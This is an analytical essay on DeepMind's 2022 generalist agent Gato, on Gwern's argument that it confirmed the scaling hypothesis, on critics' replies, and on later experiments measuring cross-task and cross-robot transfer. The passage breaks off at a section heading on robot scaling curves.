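# Gwern's 2022 reading of DeepMind's Gato and the forecast of scaled-up generalist agents

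## What Gato was and what Gwern wrote about it

Gato is a neural network that DeepMind, Google's London-based AI laboratory, announced on 12 May 2022. It could play Atari games, caption images, hold a simple conversation and stack blocks with a real robot arm, all with a single set of weights. DeepMind's paper *A Generalist Agent* (2022) describes its training on 604 tasks. Gato was small even for 2022, with about 1.2 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and on most tasks it performed worse than systems built for one task alone. People argued about it mainly because of what it might imply for larger networks.

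Gwern Branwen writes pseudonymous essays about AI, statistics and psychology at gwern.net. Gwern had argued since 2020 that simple networks become more capable as they grow, and in May 2022 read Gato as confirmation.

The 2020 argument appears in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay about OpenAI's language model GPT-3. GPT-3 was 117 times larger than its predecessor, GPT-2, and OpenAI trained it the same way, to predict the next piece of text. Yet it could pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt, which nobody had designed it to do. Gwern used the phrase "blessings of scale" for such effects, in which problems that seem to need clever algorithms disappear when the model and its data get large enough. According to the scaling hypothesis, intelligence in general works this way, and simple units and simple learning rules can produce it given enough varied experience and computing power.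 In the strong form of the hypothesis, researchers who have found an architecture that scales can just keep training bigger networks, and more sophisticated behaviour will emerge because it is the easiest way to do well on all the tasks and data at once.

Gwern's explanation for why variety should help was that "neural nets are lazy". A network learns shortcuts and memorised answers first because they take up less room. A table of a few thousand sums takes less room than a procedure for addition, so a network with little data will store the table. With enough different sums, the table takes more room than the procedure, and the network learns the procedure instead. Gwern cited experiments with CoinRun and Procgen, two families of computer-generated game levels. Agents trained on hundreds of levels learned those levels one by one and did worse on others, while agents trained on thousands began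 to cope with levels they had not seen before. If that pattern holds for whole tasks, adding tasks may hurt performance at first and then improve it.

Gwern admits in the essay to having doubted scaling for years before coming to believe in it. Gwern thought DeepMind held only a "weak scaling hypothesis", that researchers would have to invent the parts of an intelligent system one at a time, though each part might then grow very large. Gato was a plain transformer trained on all its tasks at once, so Gwern found it noteworthy partly because DeepMind had built it.

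### From screen to button press

A transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, takes a sequence of tokens, which are small coded units, and predicts the next one. DeepMind's researchers made Gato by turning every kind of data into such sequences.

Text becomes whole numbers from 0 to 31,999, each standing for a word or part of a word. Button presses are already whole numbers and stay below 1,024. Joint angles and motor torques are continuous, so the software compresses each reading into the range from −1 to 1, sorts it into one of 1,024 equal bins, and numbers the bins from 32,000 upward. Images are entered as square patches. A button press and part of a word can share a number, so the network has to infer from the surrounding sequence which one it represents.

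At each step of an Atari game, the emulator produces a frame, and the software cuts it into patches of 16 by 16 pixels, in reading order. A frame of 80 by 64 pixels gives 20 patches. A small convolutional network converts each patch into a vector, the form in which the transformer receives all its input. A separator token then marks where an action is due. The transformer gives a probability to every possible next token, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. The chosen token stands for a joystick move or a button. The emulator carries out the action and produces the next frame, which the software adds to the end of the sequence.

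A robot arm needs several numbers for each movement. DeepMind's *A Generalist Agent* (2022), the announcement that accompanied the paper, explains that Gato produces these numbers one at a time, each depending on those before it. Gato's context window holds 1,024 tokens, or about 46 steps of play at 22 tokens per step (20 image patches, a separator and an action).

In training, the network receives whole recorded sequences, but only some of its predictions count. The researchers minimised this loss:

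$$\mathcal{L}(\theta,\mathcal{B}) = -\sum_{b=1}^{|\mathcal{B}|}\sum_{l=1}^{L} m(b,l)\,\log p_\theta\!\left(s^{(b)}_l \mid s^{(b)}_1,\dots,s^{(b)}_{l-1}\right)$$

Here $\mathcal{B}$ is a batch of sequences, each $L$ tokens long, and $s^{(b)}_l$ is the token at position $l$ of sequence $b$. The network, with weights $\theta$, assigns that token probability $p_\theta$ given all the tokens before it. The mask $m(b,l)$ is 1 where the token is text or a recorded action, and 0 where it is an image patch or a sensor reading. Training therefore penalizes the network for giving low probability to the text or the demonstrator's next action, but not for failing to predict the next image or sensor reading.

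The formula doesn't include scores or rewards. Gato learned by imitation, and for the control tasks it mostly imitated other programs. DeepMind's researchers recorded the observations and actions of specialist agents, which had been trained by trial and error (reinforcement learning). Control data made up about 85% of Gato's training data, and text and captioned images made up the rest. For the simulated control tasks, the researchers kept only episodes that reached at least 80% of the expert's score. Some experts were recorded on tasks they hadn't trained on. For the 3D environments of DeepMind Lab, the researchers trained one agent on 18 tasks and recorded it on 255.

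Many tasks look alike at the first frame, and Gato has no input that names the task. A robot arm above the same blocks might have to stack them or push them apart. To indicate the task, the researchers used demonstrations. They began a quarter of the training sequences with a segment of another episode from the same demonstrator on the same task. Half of these segments came from the end of the episode, where the goal is visible. When Gato runs, a recorded demonstration can go in the same place, much as a few worked examples in a prompt steer a language model.

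DeepMind's researchers chose the largest model that could control a robot arm in real time on the hardware they had. It had around 1.2 billion parameters, while GPT-3 had 175 billion. Nothing in Gato's results gave them a reason to stop at that size. Lennart Heim, who researches the computing power behind AI, estimated that training Gato cost about $50,000, compared with more than $11 million for PaLM, Google's large language model from the same spring. Both estimates appear in *DeepMind's generalist AI, Gato*, an explainer on the Effective Altruism Forum.

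### What Gwern concluded

Gwern's main response was a comment on the forum LessWrong in May 2022. The first of its two points was that "Scaling Just Works". Gwern professed to be shocked by how unshocking the results were. Someone who accepted the scaling hypothesis would have expected a transformer trained on hundreds of tasks to learn them all and to improve with size along a familiar curve, and that is what DeepMind reported. Most technologies eventually stop improving, so Gwern advised counting each time deep learning could have stopped and didn't.

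The second point was that multi-task learning is "just another blessing of scale". Gwern recalled that when researchers had tried to train one network on many Atari games at once, the games interfered with each other and the attempt failed. Getting one network to learn the whole set took careful engineering, such as PopArt, a method less than four years old at the time. Later results hinted that transformers might not need such help. One example was the Decision Transformer, which treats reinforcement learning as predicting sequences of rewards, observations and actions. But those tests covered few tasks, and interference might still have appeared with more. DeepMind trained Gato on several families of games, simulated robots and text from the internet, and did nothing special to prevent interference.

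The history behind this second point is real, but it supports the lesson less clearly than Gwern suggested. In *Policy Distillation*, Rusu, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues (2015) used reinforcement learning to train a single network on several Atari games. They found this "extremely challenging", and the network generally performed worse than agents trained on one game each. They suspected that the causes were interference between the games' strategies, differences in the scale of rewards, and the instability of learning value functions, a network's estimates of future score.

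PopArt deals with the scale of rewards. In the usual algorithms, the size of each change to the weights grows with the size of the score, so a game that pays out thousands of points drowns one that pays out single points. Clipping all rewards to a narrow range helps only partly, because games also differ in how often they pay. Hessel, Soyer and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt*, kept a running mean $\mu_i$ and standard deviation $\sigma_i$ of the returns $G$ (total future reward) in each game $i$, and trained the network on the rescaled quantity

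$$\frac{G-\mu_i}{\sigma_i}.$$

Since $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ change as the agent improves, the method also adjusts the last layer of the value estimate at each update so that these changes don't disturb what the network has already learned. A single agent's median score on 57 Atari games rose from 59.7% to 110.7% with clipped rewards and from 0.3% to 107.0% with unclipped rewards, where 0% is random play and 100% is a human player.

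Both agents in that comparison used the same architecture, so joint training worked in 2018 because of a change of units, not a larger network. The paper by Rusu and colleagues contains an even more awkward precedent. After joint reinforcement learning had disappointed them, they trained ten separate experts and then taught one new network to reproduce the experts' choices, a procedure called distillation. The single network kept 89.3% of the experts' performance, as a geometric mean, and outscored the expert on five of the ten games. It did badly on a few, reaching only 31.8% of the expert's score in Space Invaders.

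Gato's recipe for control tasks is close to that one. A network that imitates recorded actions has no reward scale to balance and no value function to destabilise, so Gato avoided two of the three suspected causes of trouble regardless of its size. Gwern's claim that joint training on Atari "did not work, at all" is true at most of joint reinforcement learning, and is too strong even there, since the plain agent scored 59.7% before PopArt. Gato still went well beyond the 2015 network, which played ten games using a label to identify the game and a separate output layer for each. Gato handled hundreds of very different tasks with one shared output and no labels, which was good evidence that a single network with 1.2 billion parameters can learn many tasks by imitation. It is harder to say how much of this was due to scale, because DeepMind had also changed the training method.

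A reply below the explainer on the Effective Altruism Forum took the argument further. It answered a reader who had noted that Gato was generally no better than specialists and that its tasks seemed to help each other little. The reader thought this pointed, if anything, towards a future of many separate AI services rather than a single artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do most of what people can do. The reply called Gato "strong evidence for monolithic AGIs". Gwern almost certainly wrote the reply. Others in the thread refer to Gwern's comments by name, and the reply shares its examples with *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (2022), an essay Gwern posted on Reddit the same month.

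Gwern replied by comparing Gato with the first GPT models, which also lost to specialised systems on many tests. Gwern judged a method by whether it improves with size and whether its faults look easy to fix. Gato trained stably, and old failures of multi-task learning had largely vanished in a model perhaps a hundredth the size of those others were planning. The reader had also worried that teaching Gato a new task would mean retraining it on everything. Gwern answered that one can fine-tune the existing model on the new task and mix in some of the old recordings so that it doesn't forget the earlier tasks.

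But Gwern also grants in the reply that Gato has "ambiguous transfer", and this is the weak point in the argument. Gwern had two observations: the tasks did not badly interfere with each other, and performance rose with size. Neither establishes positive transfer, in which practice at one task makes another easier. A network with enough capacity could produce both results by learning hundreds of skills separately. Gwern expected broad transfer to come with size because it had done so in language models. That analogy was reasonable, but in May 2022 it had not been confirmed.

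In a second comment under *DeepMind's generalist AI, Gato*, Gwern argued that an imitator can beat its teachers and thought it a common mistake to believe otherwise. Experts make random errors, and a network that has learned their policy need not copy them. Experts also have different strengths, so a network could combine one player's opening with another's endgame. Gwern also claimed that a Decision Transformer models the environment as well as the player, so it can plan ahead using its own predictions, and that a user can prompt it with a high reward to get better play.

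Gwern was unsure whether Gato counted as a Decision Transformer, and guessed that it would end up as one in practice, since such networks usually learn to predict every token in the sequence. But the mask in the loss meant that Gato was never trained to predict observations or rewards, which rules this out. The points about planning and about prompting for a high score therefore don't apply to Gato, though Gwern added that later agents could easily be trained differently.

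On 14 May 2022, Nando de Freitas, one of the DeepMind researchers behind Gato, answered an article that had likened Gato to a games console with 600 titles in memory. "It's all about scale now! The Game is Over!" de Freitas wrote in a Twitter thread, which The Next Web reprinted in full. The thread added that solving the remaining challenges of scale, including better memory, more efficient computation and new kinds of data, would deliver AGI. Gwern also thought scaling was the way forward but was less certain, and wrote in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* that a larger successor, "Gato2", might or might not generalise remarkably.

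## What Gato's own experiments showed about scale and transfer

DeepMind's main evidence that Gato improves with size is a single graph. The researchers trained three versions of the network, with 79 million, 364 million and 1.18 billion parameters, and tracked each one's performance during training. The larger models did better after the same number of training tokens. Gwern's remark that scaling just works is based largely on this result.

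Each point on the graph condenses hundreds of tasks into one number. The researchers rescaled the model's average score $s_\tau$ on each task $\tau$ so that random play, $r_\tau$, became 0 and the expert's score, $e_\tau$, became 100. They then averaged the tasks within each of the $D$ domains (families of tasks such as Atari or DeepMind Lab), and finally averaged the domains:

$$R=\frac{1}{D}\sum_{d=1}^{D}\frac{1}{T_d}\sum_{\tau\in d}100\cdot\frac{s_\tau-r_\tau}{e_\tau-r_\tau}$$

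Here $T_d$ is the number of tasks in domain $d$. Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle that is its own domain, therefore counts as much as all 254 DeepMind Lab levels used in training. This keeps the Lab levels from dominating the average, but it also means that large gains in a few small domains could raise it.

Three sizes are too few to establish a power law, the kind of regular curve that lets researchers forecast a large model from small ones. For a score that approaches a ceiling, the law would look like this:

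$$R(N)=R_\infty-A\,N^{-\alpha}$$

$N$ is the number of parameters, and the ceiling $R_\infty$, the constant $A$ and the exponent $\alpha$ are all unknown. With three unknowns, a curve of this form will pass through almost any three measurements that rise and flatten, and there is no fourth measurement to test it. The ceiling can't be fixed in advance at the expert's score, because an imitator can beat its expert on some tasks. A curve that stops rising at ten billion parameters might therefore fit as well as one that keeps rising to a trillion.

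The comparison also holds training tokens equal, but not computing power. The largest model needs roughly 15 times as much computation per token as the smallest, so the graph shows that a bigger network learns more from each example, not that it learns more per dollar. The comparison covers only tasks from the training set, and a bigger network could do better on those simply by having room to store more separate skills. Gwern's first point holds in a modest form, because nothing went wrong between 79 million and 1.18 billion parameters. How far the trend would continue was a guess that relied on language models, for which researchers had much longer scaling curves.

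### How well one network did at everything

Gato scored above half of the expert's level on more than 450 of the 604 tasks, averaged over 50 attempts at each. On Meta-World, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, it scored above 50% of the expert's level on 44 of 45 tasks, but above 90% on only three. In BabyAI, where an agent follows written instructions in a grid of rooms, it scored over 80% on nearly every level. On the hardest level, BossLevel, it scored 75%, while two published systems trained on that level alone with a million demonstrations scored 77% and 90%.

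The 450 tasks are less varied than they sound, because more than two fifths of them are DeepMind Lab levels. The "expert" there had never trained on most of those levels, so it was easier to match than the Atari experts, which had each practised one game for 200 million steps. Still, nobody in the debate disputed that a single network did passably at an unusually wide range of tasks.

The robot arm allowed a cleaner comparison with a specialist. DeepMind's stacking benchmark uses sets of three oddly shaped objects, and the researchers kept five sets out of the training data. In 200 attempts per set on the real robot, Gato succeeded 50.2% of the time, compared with 49% for an earlier system trained only to stack. With 1,000 attempts in all, Gato's figure would typically vary by about a point and a half by chance, so this is a tie. But Gato did 11 points better than the earlier system on one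 set and 6 points worse on another.

The tie is a good result for Gwern's second point, since Gato stacked no worse than its rival while sharing its weights with hundreds of unrelated tasks. But the rival had a different design, so the tie doesn't show how well Gato's own architecture would have stacked if trained only on stacking.

### Four tasks that Gato had never seen

To test transfer directly, DeepMind's researchers removed four tasks from the training data, one from each of four domains. They had hoped to teach Gato a new task by placing demonstrations in its prompt, but recorded episodes take up too many tokens for enough to fit. Instead, they fine-tuned the network on small numbers of demonstrations, using the 364-million-parameter version to save computing power.

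The researchers compared four starting points: a network pretrained on everything, one pretrained only on the new task's own domain, one pretrained only on text and images, and one with random weights. If broad training helps, the first network should learn fastest. During fine-tuning, the researchers tested each network every 100 steps, smoothed the scores, and reported the highest smoothed value. This procedure favors lucky peaks, but it was the same for all four networks.

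In the cartpole task, a cart must swing a pole upright and balance it. The network pretrained on all the data did best, and the one pretrained only on data from the task's own domain came second. Pretraining on text and images gave no benefit over starting from random weights.

The top of the ranking was the same on Assembly, a Meta-World task for a simulated robot arm. The full mixture had a smaller advantage, but it appeared at every number of demonstrations. Text and images made performance worse on this task, a case of negative transfer.

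The DeepMind Lab task is to collect apples in a 3D environment. Pretraining on other Lab levels brought the network close to the maximum reward of 19, so adding further domains could hardly help. Pretraining on text and images also helped, though it did not in the other two tasks, cartpole and assembly. DeepMind's researchers suggested that the Lab's scenes look natural enough for a network that has learned to caption photographs to reuse some of what it learned. In cartpole and assembly, the network receives positions and speeds as numbers instead of images.

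No kind of pretraining helped Gato learn Atari boxing, not even pretraining on other Atari games. The network with random initial weights seemed to learn better than any of the pretrained ones. DeepMind's researchers attributed this to the game's appearance, which is unlike anything else in the data.

There was some positive transfer between domains in three of the four tasks. In the apple task, text and images helped a network that had not been trained on other Lab levels. In cartpole and assembly, the extra help may have come from similar tasks that DeepMind classified as separate domains. Cartpole, Meta-World and several other domains in the mixture run on the same physics simulator, MuJoCo, and represent the world as similar lists of numbers. Gwern's forecast was about how transfer changes as networks grow, which the experiment did not test because it used only one network size. Running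 it at all three sizes would have shown whether the harm in boxing shrinks in a larger network.

DeepMind varied both model size and the amount of new data only in its robot stacking experiments. In simulation, the researchers fine-tuned all three sizes of Gato to stack unfamiliar shapes. The 79-million-parameter model was clearly the worst. The middle model overfitted when given only one episode, but in general the larger models needed fewer episodes to adapt. Full-sized Gato matched the expert after ten episodes and surpassed it after 100 or 1,000. This experiment supports Gwern's reading better than the main scaling graph does because it tests learning something new, although the new task was still stacking, with different blocks.

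In a harder variation, Gato had to stack a blue object on a green one, although the robot always puts red on blue in its pretraining data. The researchers spent 2 hours and 45 minutes recording 500 demonstrations of the new task with a 3D mouse, then fine-tuned Gato on them along with a few simulated episodes. It succeeded 60% of the time on the real robot. A network trained from scratch on blue-on-green demonstrations succeeded once in 200 attempts. It usually moved towards the blue object and sometimes lifted it onto the green one, but almost never left a stable stack.

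The benefit from pretraining was very large, but the experiment doesn't show which part of the pretraining produced it. Gato's pretraining data already included a great deal of stacking with the same kind of arm, so a network pretrained on stacking alone might have done just as well, and the Atari games and captions may have contributed nothing.

### Twenty-three games or forty-four

The Atari results are the hardest to reconcile with Gwern's second point. DeepMind's researchers trained another network with Gato's architecture and the same 1.18 billion parameters on only the 51 Atari games. It beat the average human on 44 of them, while Gato reached human level on 23. On the seven games where the Atari-only network fell short, the experts that supplied its demonstrations were also below human level, so it did about as well as anyone could expect.

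Sharing the network with other tasks therefore kept Gato from human-level play on at least 21 games. Something about the training mixture plainly reduced its Atari performance, although some early readers on LessWrong had been impressed because they thought new tasks did not reduce performance on old ones.

DeepMind's researchers attributed the gap to limited capacity and took it as a sign that a larger Gato would do better. That is plausible, since scores did rise with size. But they also reported a Meta-World specialist with only 79 million parameters that succeeded 96.6% of the time across 50 tasks, in a domain where Gato rarely came within 10% of its expert. The two results aren't strictly comparable, because they use different measures and the specialist learned from different recordings. Still, by a crude division, the specialist had about 1.6 million parameters per task and Gato had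 about 2 million. If capacity were the whole problem, Gato should have done well on Meta-World. The Atari specialist had about 23 million parameters per game, so capacity may matter more there, where the network must also process images.

Gato also trained on much less Atari data than the specialist. Each of its training batches mixed the domains roughly evenly, with some adjustment for dataset size and quality, while the specialist trained only on Atari. Gato would have had to train many times as long to cover as much Atari data. If this shortage explains the gap, longer training would narrow it without adding parameters.

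The remaining possibility is interference in the strict sense, where learning to caption a photograph or move a robot's joint changes weights that are needed for Atari. The boxing result hints at this, because pretrained weights were a worse starting point than random ones. A fair test, which DeepMind did not report, would train Gato until it had seen as much Atari as the specialist, then repeat the run with a larger network. If equal practice closed the gap, the cause would be the training mixture. If only the larger network closed it, the cause would be limited capacity or interference, a distinction that matters little for Gwern's purposes because more parameters would fix both.

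I think Gato's results support only a narrower version of Gwern's claim. Joint training no longer caused performance to collapse, but it still reduced it. If scale eliminates that loss on Atari, it does so somewhere above 1.18 billion parameters.

### A folder of specialists

The pseudonymous machine-learning researcher nostalgebraist, who had written at length about the failings of GPT models, found Gato thoroughly underwhelming. In a LessWrong comment, nostalgebraist argued that Gato does nothing beyond distillation and is no more of a generalist than a cloud storage folder containing all the specialist agents and a small script that picks which one to run. Nostalgebraist compared adding text to the training data to uploading a poor language model to the same folder, where it "just sits there".

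The practical argument is that training Gato requires first training the agents that supply its demonstrations, so someone with a new task could instead fine-tune whichever of those agents is closest to it. This avoids training Gato, and the individual agents are mostly smaller and cheaper to run. According to nostalgebraist, earlier work on the same stacking benchmark had done roughly this, with broadly similar results. Nostalgebraist had no doubt that Gato would improve with scale, as almost everything worth doing did by 2022, but wanted to know whether it would ever be the best available way to do anything.

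One reply disputed the premise that the specialists are always available. Demonstrations can come from people, from searches too slow to run in practice, from agents that have been deleted or whose owners won't share them, or from programs that rely on information that is unavailable when the task is done for real. For example, the BabyAI demonstrations in Gato's training data came from a hand-written bot that can see facts about the level that are hidden from an ordinary player, so the bot could not simply replace Gato.

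The reply is right about the method in general, but it is less convincing for Gato in particular. DeepMind had trained most of the agents that generated the control data and could have fine-tuned the one trained on the most similar task for comparison. Without that baseline, the held-out tasks show only that pretraining often beats training from scratch, which few people doubted. Nostalgebraist answered that human data was irrelevant because everyone was discussing the control results, and that the paper's additional stacking experiments had better results without the other kinds of data.

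Nostalgebraist also corrected a common misreading of the stacking results. The "expert" that Gato overtook after fine-tuning had never trained on the test shapes, so it was a baseline and not the best stacker available. The correction is fair, but Gato had learned from recorded episodes of that same expert, so it did surpass the agent it imitated, as Gwern had said an imitator could. In this experiment the researchers also gave the network information about how well each recorded episode had gone, which they did not normally do. This would have helped it separate good stacking from bad.

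Oliver Sourbut, writing on the Alignment Forum as a self-declared devil's advocate, concluded from the held-out tasks that fine-tuning is fast when pretraining included closely related tasks, slow when it did not, and worse than training from scratch when pretraining was a distraction, as in boxing. He suspected that Gato learns to recognise the task from the format of its input, then uses largely separate skills for each task.

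DeepMind's analysis of the network's internal activity is consistent with that guess but doesn't settle it. The researchers averaged the activity at the middle layer over short stretches of play on 11 tasks and plotted the results in two dimensions. Each task formed its own cluster, but clusters from the same domain lay near each other. A network that shared skills between related tasks could produce the same plot.

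Sourbut's summary slightly understates the transfer. On cartpole and assembly, pretraining on the full mixture beat pretraining only on data from the task's own domain, and the apple task gained something from photographs and text. Sourbut allowed for such gains but thought they came from better image processing, or from weights that any training would have moved into a more workable range, neither of which would be a general ability to plan or act. More held-out tasks could have tested this explanation, and Sourbut asked for them, especially for more than one Atari game.

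Sourbut also questioned whether Gato was small for what it did. DQN, the DeepMind system that learned Atari games from the screen in the early 2010s, used a little over a million parameters per game, had no demonstrations to copy, and played a quarter as many steps as each of Gato's Atari experts. Gato's billion parameters are plenty for Atari by that standard. Gwern had in mind a comparison with language models, and Gato is small only compared with them.

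Defenders of Gato replied that its current scores mattered less than how performance improved with scale. One commenter told nostalgebraist that significant transfer would have been surprising in so small a model trained on so few tasks, and that a single network was worth caring about because transfer should appear as it grows. Nostalgebraist agreed that this might happen, but pointed out that the same money could train a network on more of the relevant data. The best mixture would then lie somewhere between one related task and everything at once. DeepMind had measured the effect of scale most broadly on familiar tasks, and for new tasks the defenders could cite only the stacking experiment and an analogy with GPT-3.

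A larger model would have been a better test, and cost was not the obstacle. A LessWrong commenter gave the arithmetic behind the $50,000 estimate for training Gato. DeepMind used 256 of Google's TPUv3 chips for four days, which costs about $49,000 at the public price of $2 per chip-hour. The commenter estimated that a developer with PaLM's budget could train a model 106 times as large as Gato, with about 125 billion parameters.

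That estimate assumes the Chinchilla rule of about 20 training tokens per parameter, which DeepMind had derived from language models earlier in 2022. Gato had seen roughly 500 billion tokens, more than 400 per parameter, so a developer with a bigger budget could spend most of it on making the model larger. It was unknown whether the rule holds for joystick moves and joint angles. The $49,000 also leaves out the cost of training the experts. A model of 125 billion parameters would have been far too slow to steer DeepMind's robot arm, but speed was no barrier in games and simulations, which can be paused until the model produces its next move.

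## Later experiments on whether scale makes tasks help one another

Gato's held-out tasks showed some transfer between domains, but DeepMind tested them at only one model size. To find out whether transfer grows with size, researchers would have to train two networks at each of several sizes, one on the target task alone and the other on the target task plus others. If $R_{\text{own}}(N)$ and $R_{\text{mix}}(N)$ are the scores of these two networks at $N$ parameters, the benefit from the other tasks is

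$$T(N)=R_{\text{mix}}(N)-R_{\text{own}}(N).$$

Transfer is positive when $T$ is above zero, meaning that training on the other tasks helps, and Gwern expected $T$ to rise with network size $N$. A rise in $R_{\text{mix}}$, the performance after training on all the tasks together, doesn't by itself show that $T$ has risen, because a larger network usually does better with or without the other tasks.

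What a gain implies also depends on which other data produced it. Gato was trained mostly on control data, on the assumption that training on games would improve performance on robots and vice versa. Most later agents start instead from a network pretrained on text and images from the internet. If adding more control tasks improved performance, that would support Gwern's reading of Gato itself, and the obvious next step would be a bigger Gato trained on more games and robots. Gains from internet pretraining would support the broader scaling hypothesis, since abilities learned by simple prediction on huge amounts of data would carry over to acting, but they would not be evidence that training on Atari helps a model control a robot arm.

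### The first tests, in 2022 and 2023

Gwern recommended *Multi-Game Decision Transformers* (Lee, Nachum and colleagues, 2022), an early experiment, to Gato's critics. The researchers trained networks of 10, 40 and 200 million parameters on recordings of DQN agents playing 41 Atari games. The recordings came from every stage of the agents' training, so they included a lot of bad play. The networks learned to predict the future score as well as the next action. During play, the researchers biased the score predictions towards high but plausible values, which steered the networks away from copying the bad play. The largest network averaged 126% of human level, though agents trained on a single game still did best.

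The researchers then fine-tuned each network on five new games, using a million recorded steps per game. Performance on these games rose with network size. That is more encouraging than Gato's result on boxing, but it only shows that $R_{\text{mix}}$ rises. The baseline without pretraining used a different learning algorithm, so $T$ is unknown at every size. A later Atari study, *When should we prefer Decision Transformers for Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2023), also found that more data reliably helped, while more parameters made little difference or even hurt. With the same data, larger models beat smaller ones only above about 3.5 million parameters.

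The most direct measurement of $T$ comes from outside control. Aghajanyan, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Mixed-Modal Language Models*, ran more than 250 experiments on seven kinds of data, including text, speech, images, code and molecules. They trained networks on pairs of these, half the tokens from each, and fitted the loss (prediction error, so lower is better) with

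$$L_{\text{joint}}=\frac{L_1+L_2}{2}-C+\left(a\,N^{-\alpha}+b\,D^{-\beta}\right).$$

$L_1$ and $L_2$ are the losses of two separate networks, each with $N$ parameters and trained on one kind of data. $C$ is the most that training on both kinds of data together can reduce the loss. The bracket is the loss added by sharing a network, which shrinks as the parameters $N$ and the total tokens $D$ grow. The researchers fitted $C$ and the constants in the bracket separately for each pair. They call it competition when the added loss exceeds $C$, so that the joint network does worse than the separate ones, and synergy when $C$ is larger. They call the point where the two are equal the "competition barrier".

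Aghajanyan and colleagues used runs with up to 6.7 billion parameters to calculate that a network of 28.35 billion parameters, trained on 45.12 billion tokens, would reach the barrier for speech and text with the least compute. They then trained a 30-billion-parameter network on slightly more data. It crossed the barrier, modelling speech and text better than two networks of the same size each trained on only one of them.

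This is the pattern Gwern had predicted, but the formula is weaker evidence for it than the 30-billion-parameter run. As *Paired Multimodal Scaling Laws* (2026) points out, the formula treats synergy as a constant and sets it against competition terms that depend on size. Any pair with a positive $C$ must therefore cross the barrier eventually. The researchers checked this at full scale for only one pair, and none of their pairs included actions.

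O'Neill, Rehman and colleagues (2023) tested this with robot actions in *Open X-Embodiment*. They pooled more than a million recorded episodes from 22 kinds of robot and trained two models on data from nine robot arms. RT-1-X has 35 million parameters. RT-2-X has 55 billion and is a vision-language-action model, a network pretrained on images and text and then trained to output robot actions.

Training on pooled data from many robots helped RT-1-X where data was scarce, and it beat the original laboratory's method on four of five small datasets. But pooling lowered its success rate on robots that had plenty of recordings. On Google's robot, the network succeeded 92% of the time when trained on that robot's data alone and 73% when trained on the pooled data. On a WidowX arm at Stanford, the figures were 40% and 27%. The larger RT-2-X scored 91% and 50% on the same two tests.

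The researchers interpreted this as evidence that scale turns negative transfer into positive transfer. However, they compared the 55-billion-parameter generalist with a 35-million-parameter specialist. The larger model also had internet pretraining, so its advantage may have had little to do with training on data from the other robots.

Their further tests separate these causes better. They had Google's robot attempt skills that appeared only in recordings of the WidowX arm. A 55-billion-parameter model succeeded 27.3% of the time when trained on the Google robot's data alone and 75.8% when trained on the pooled data. Leaving the WidowX recordings out of the pool reduced success to 42.8%. A 5-billion-parameter model trained on the pooled data reached only 44.4%, even though it received a short history of images and the larger model did not. So data from other robots supplied new skills,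 and the larger model made more use of it.

Data from other robots did not help the 55-billion-parameter model handle unfamiliar objects and rooms. It scored 62% without the data and 61% with it. Internet pretraining improved both the new skills and performance in unfamiliar surroundings. Two 5-billion-parameter models had the same robot data and differed only in their initial weights. The model pretrained on the web scored 48.7% on the new skills and 47% on unfamiliar surroundings, while the model that started with random weights scored 0% and 1%.

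### From one robot body to another

By 2025 several groups were starting with much stronger pretrained models. In Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics* (2025), researchers trained a version of Gemini on recordings from ALOHA 2, a two-armed robot, and then fine-tuned it for a pair of Franka arms and for Apollo, a humanoid. On the Franka arms it succeeded 63% of the time, at most slightly better than a policy trained on a single task, but it performed far better when the researchers changed the scene, the starting positions or the shapes of the objects. This robustness could have come from Gemini or from the ALOHA recordings.

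*Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) reports a more useful experiment, because every version of the model started from Gemini and only the robot training differed. It compares training on one robot's data, on all three robots' data, and on all three with Motion Transfer, a recipe that aligns movements across different bodies. It then tests each robot on tasks that only another robot had practised. Models trained on one robot's data did badly, while those trained on all three with Motion Transfer did much better and completed some tasks outright. Gemini's internet pretraining can't explain that difference, so control data from one robot did help another.

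The benefit varied with how much data a robot already had. The humanoid, which had the least, gained the most from the other robots' recordings. Adding other robots' recordings did little for ALOHA, which had the most data, until the researchers used Motion Transfer. This result fits poorly with Gwern's claim that interference needs no special treatment, since Motion Transfer, like PopArt, is a piece of engineering. However, the researchers didn't test whether a larger model could do without it.

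The robotics company Physical Intelligence came closer to measuring how transfer grows. In *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues (2025) studied when a robot can learn from recordings of people. People wore cameras while they tidied, cleared tables and sorted eggs, and software tracked their hands. The researchers treated these recordings as data from one more kind of robot. They pretrained versions of the company's π0.5 model on robot datasets of increasing size and variety, then fine-tuned each version with and without the human recordings. The difference between each version's two scores is $T$, measured against the robot data instead of the number of parameters.

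The human recordings gave no benefit when pretraining had too little variety, but they raised scores on all four tasks when pretraining used the full robot mixture. Success at tidying a spice rack in an unfamiliar home rose from 32% to 71%, and at tidying a dresser from 25% to 50%. The score for clearing a table with new objects rose from 53% to 63%. In the egg task, the robot data showed eggs being placed in cartons but never sorted by colour, and adding the human recordings raised sorting accuracy from 57% to 78%. The human data for all four tasks totalled only 14 hours.

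The network's internal activity suggests a reason. Without robot pretraining, human and robot recordings formed separate clusters, which overlapped more as pretraining became more varied. This is the best support so far for Gwern's expectation as applied to control data, because training on more robot tasks helped the network learn from a different kind of body. However, all four tasks were household manipulation, which makes them much more alike than Atari and stacking blocks, and the human recordings showed exactly what the robot lacked.

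*EgoX* (2026) widened the pretraining mixture in steps, starting with recordings of people, then adding data from other robots, and finally data from the target robot's other tasks. Average performance in unfamiliar conditions improved at each step. Each step added data as well as variety, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

Adding robots to the training data does not always help. In *Cross-Embodiment Offline Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous Robot Datasets* (2026), one model trained on many robots scored lower on average than separate models. Four of the quadrupeds improved substantially, but the humanoids H1 and G1, which had few similar robots in the data, did much worse. The harm appeared only when the recordings contained a lot of poor behaviour, and disappeared with expert recordings. Gato's training data for simulated control tasks included only good episodes, which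 avoided most of that problem.

Mixing data from different robots can also do harm because the same numbers can mean different movements on each robot. In *Unify Robot Actions in Camera Frame* (2025), pretraining on a raw mixture of such data sometimes gave worse results than no robot pretraining. Expressing every movement relative to the camera prevented this. Transfer between robot bodies had still not become routine by 2026. *LAP* (2026) describes the lack of such transfer as a significant limitation of the best vision-language-action models.

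### Scaling curves for robots

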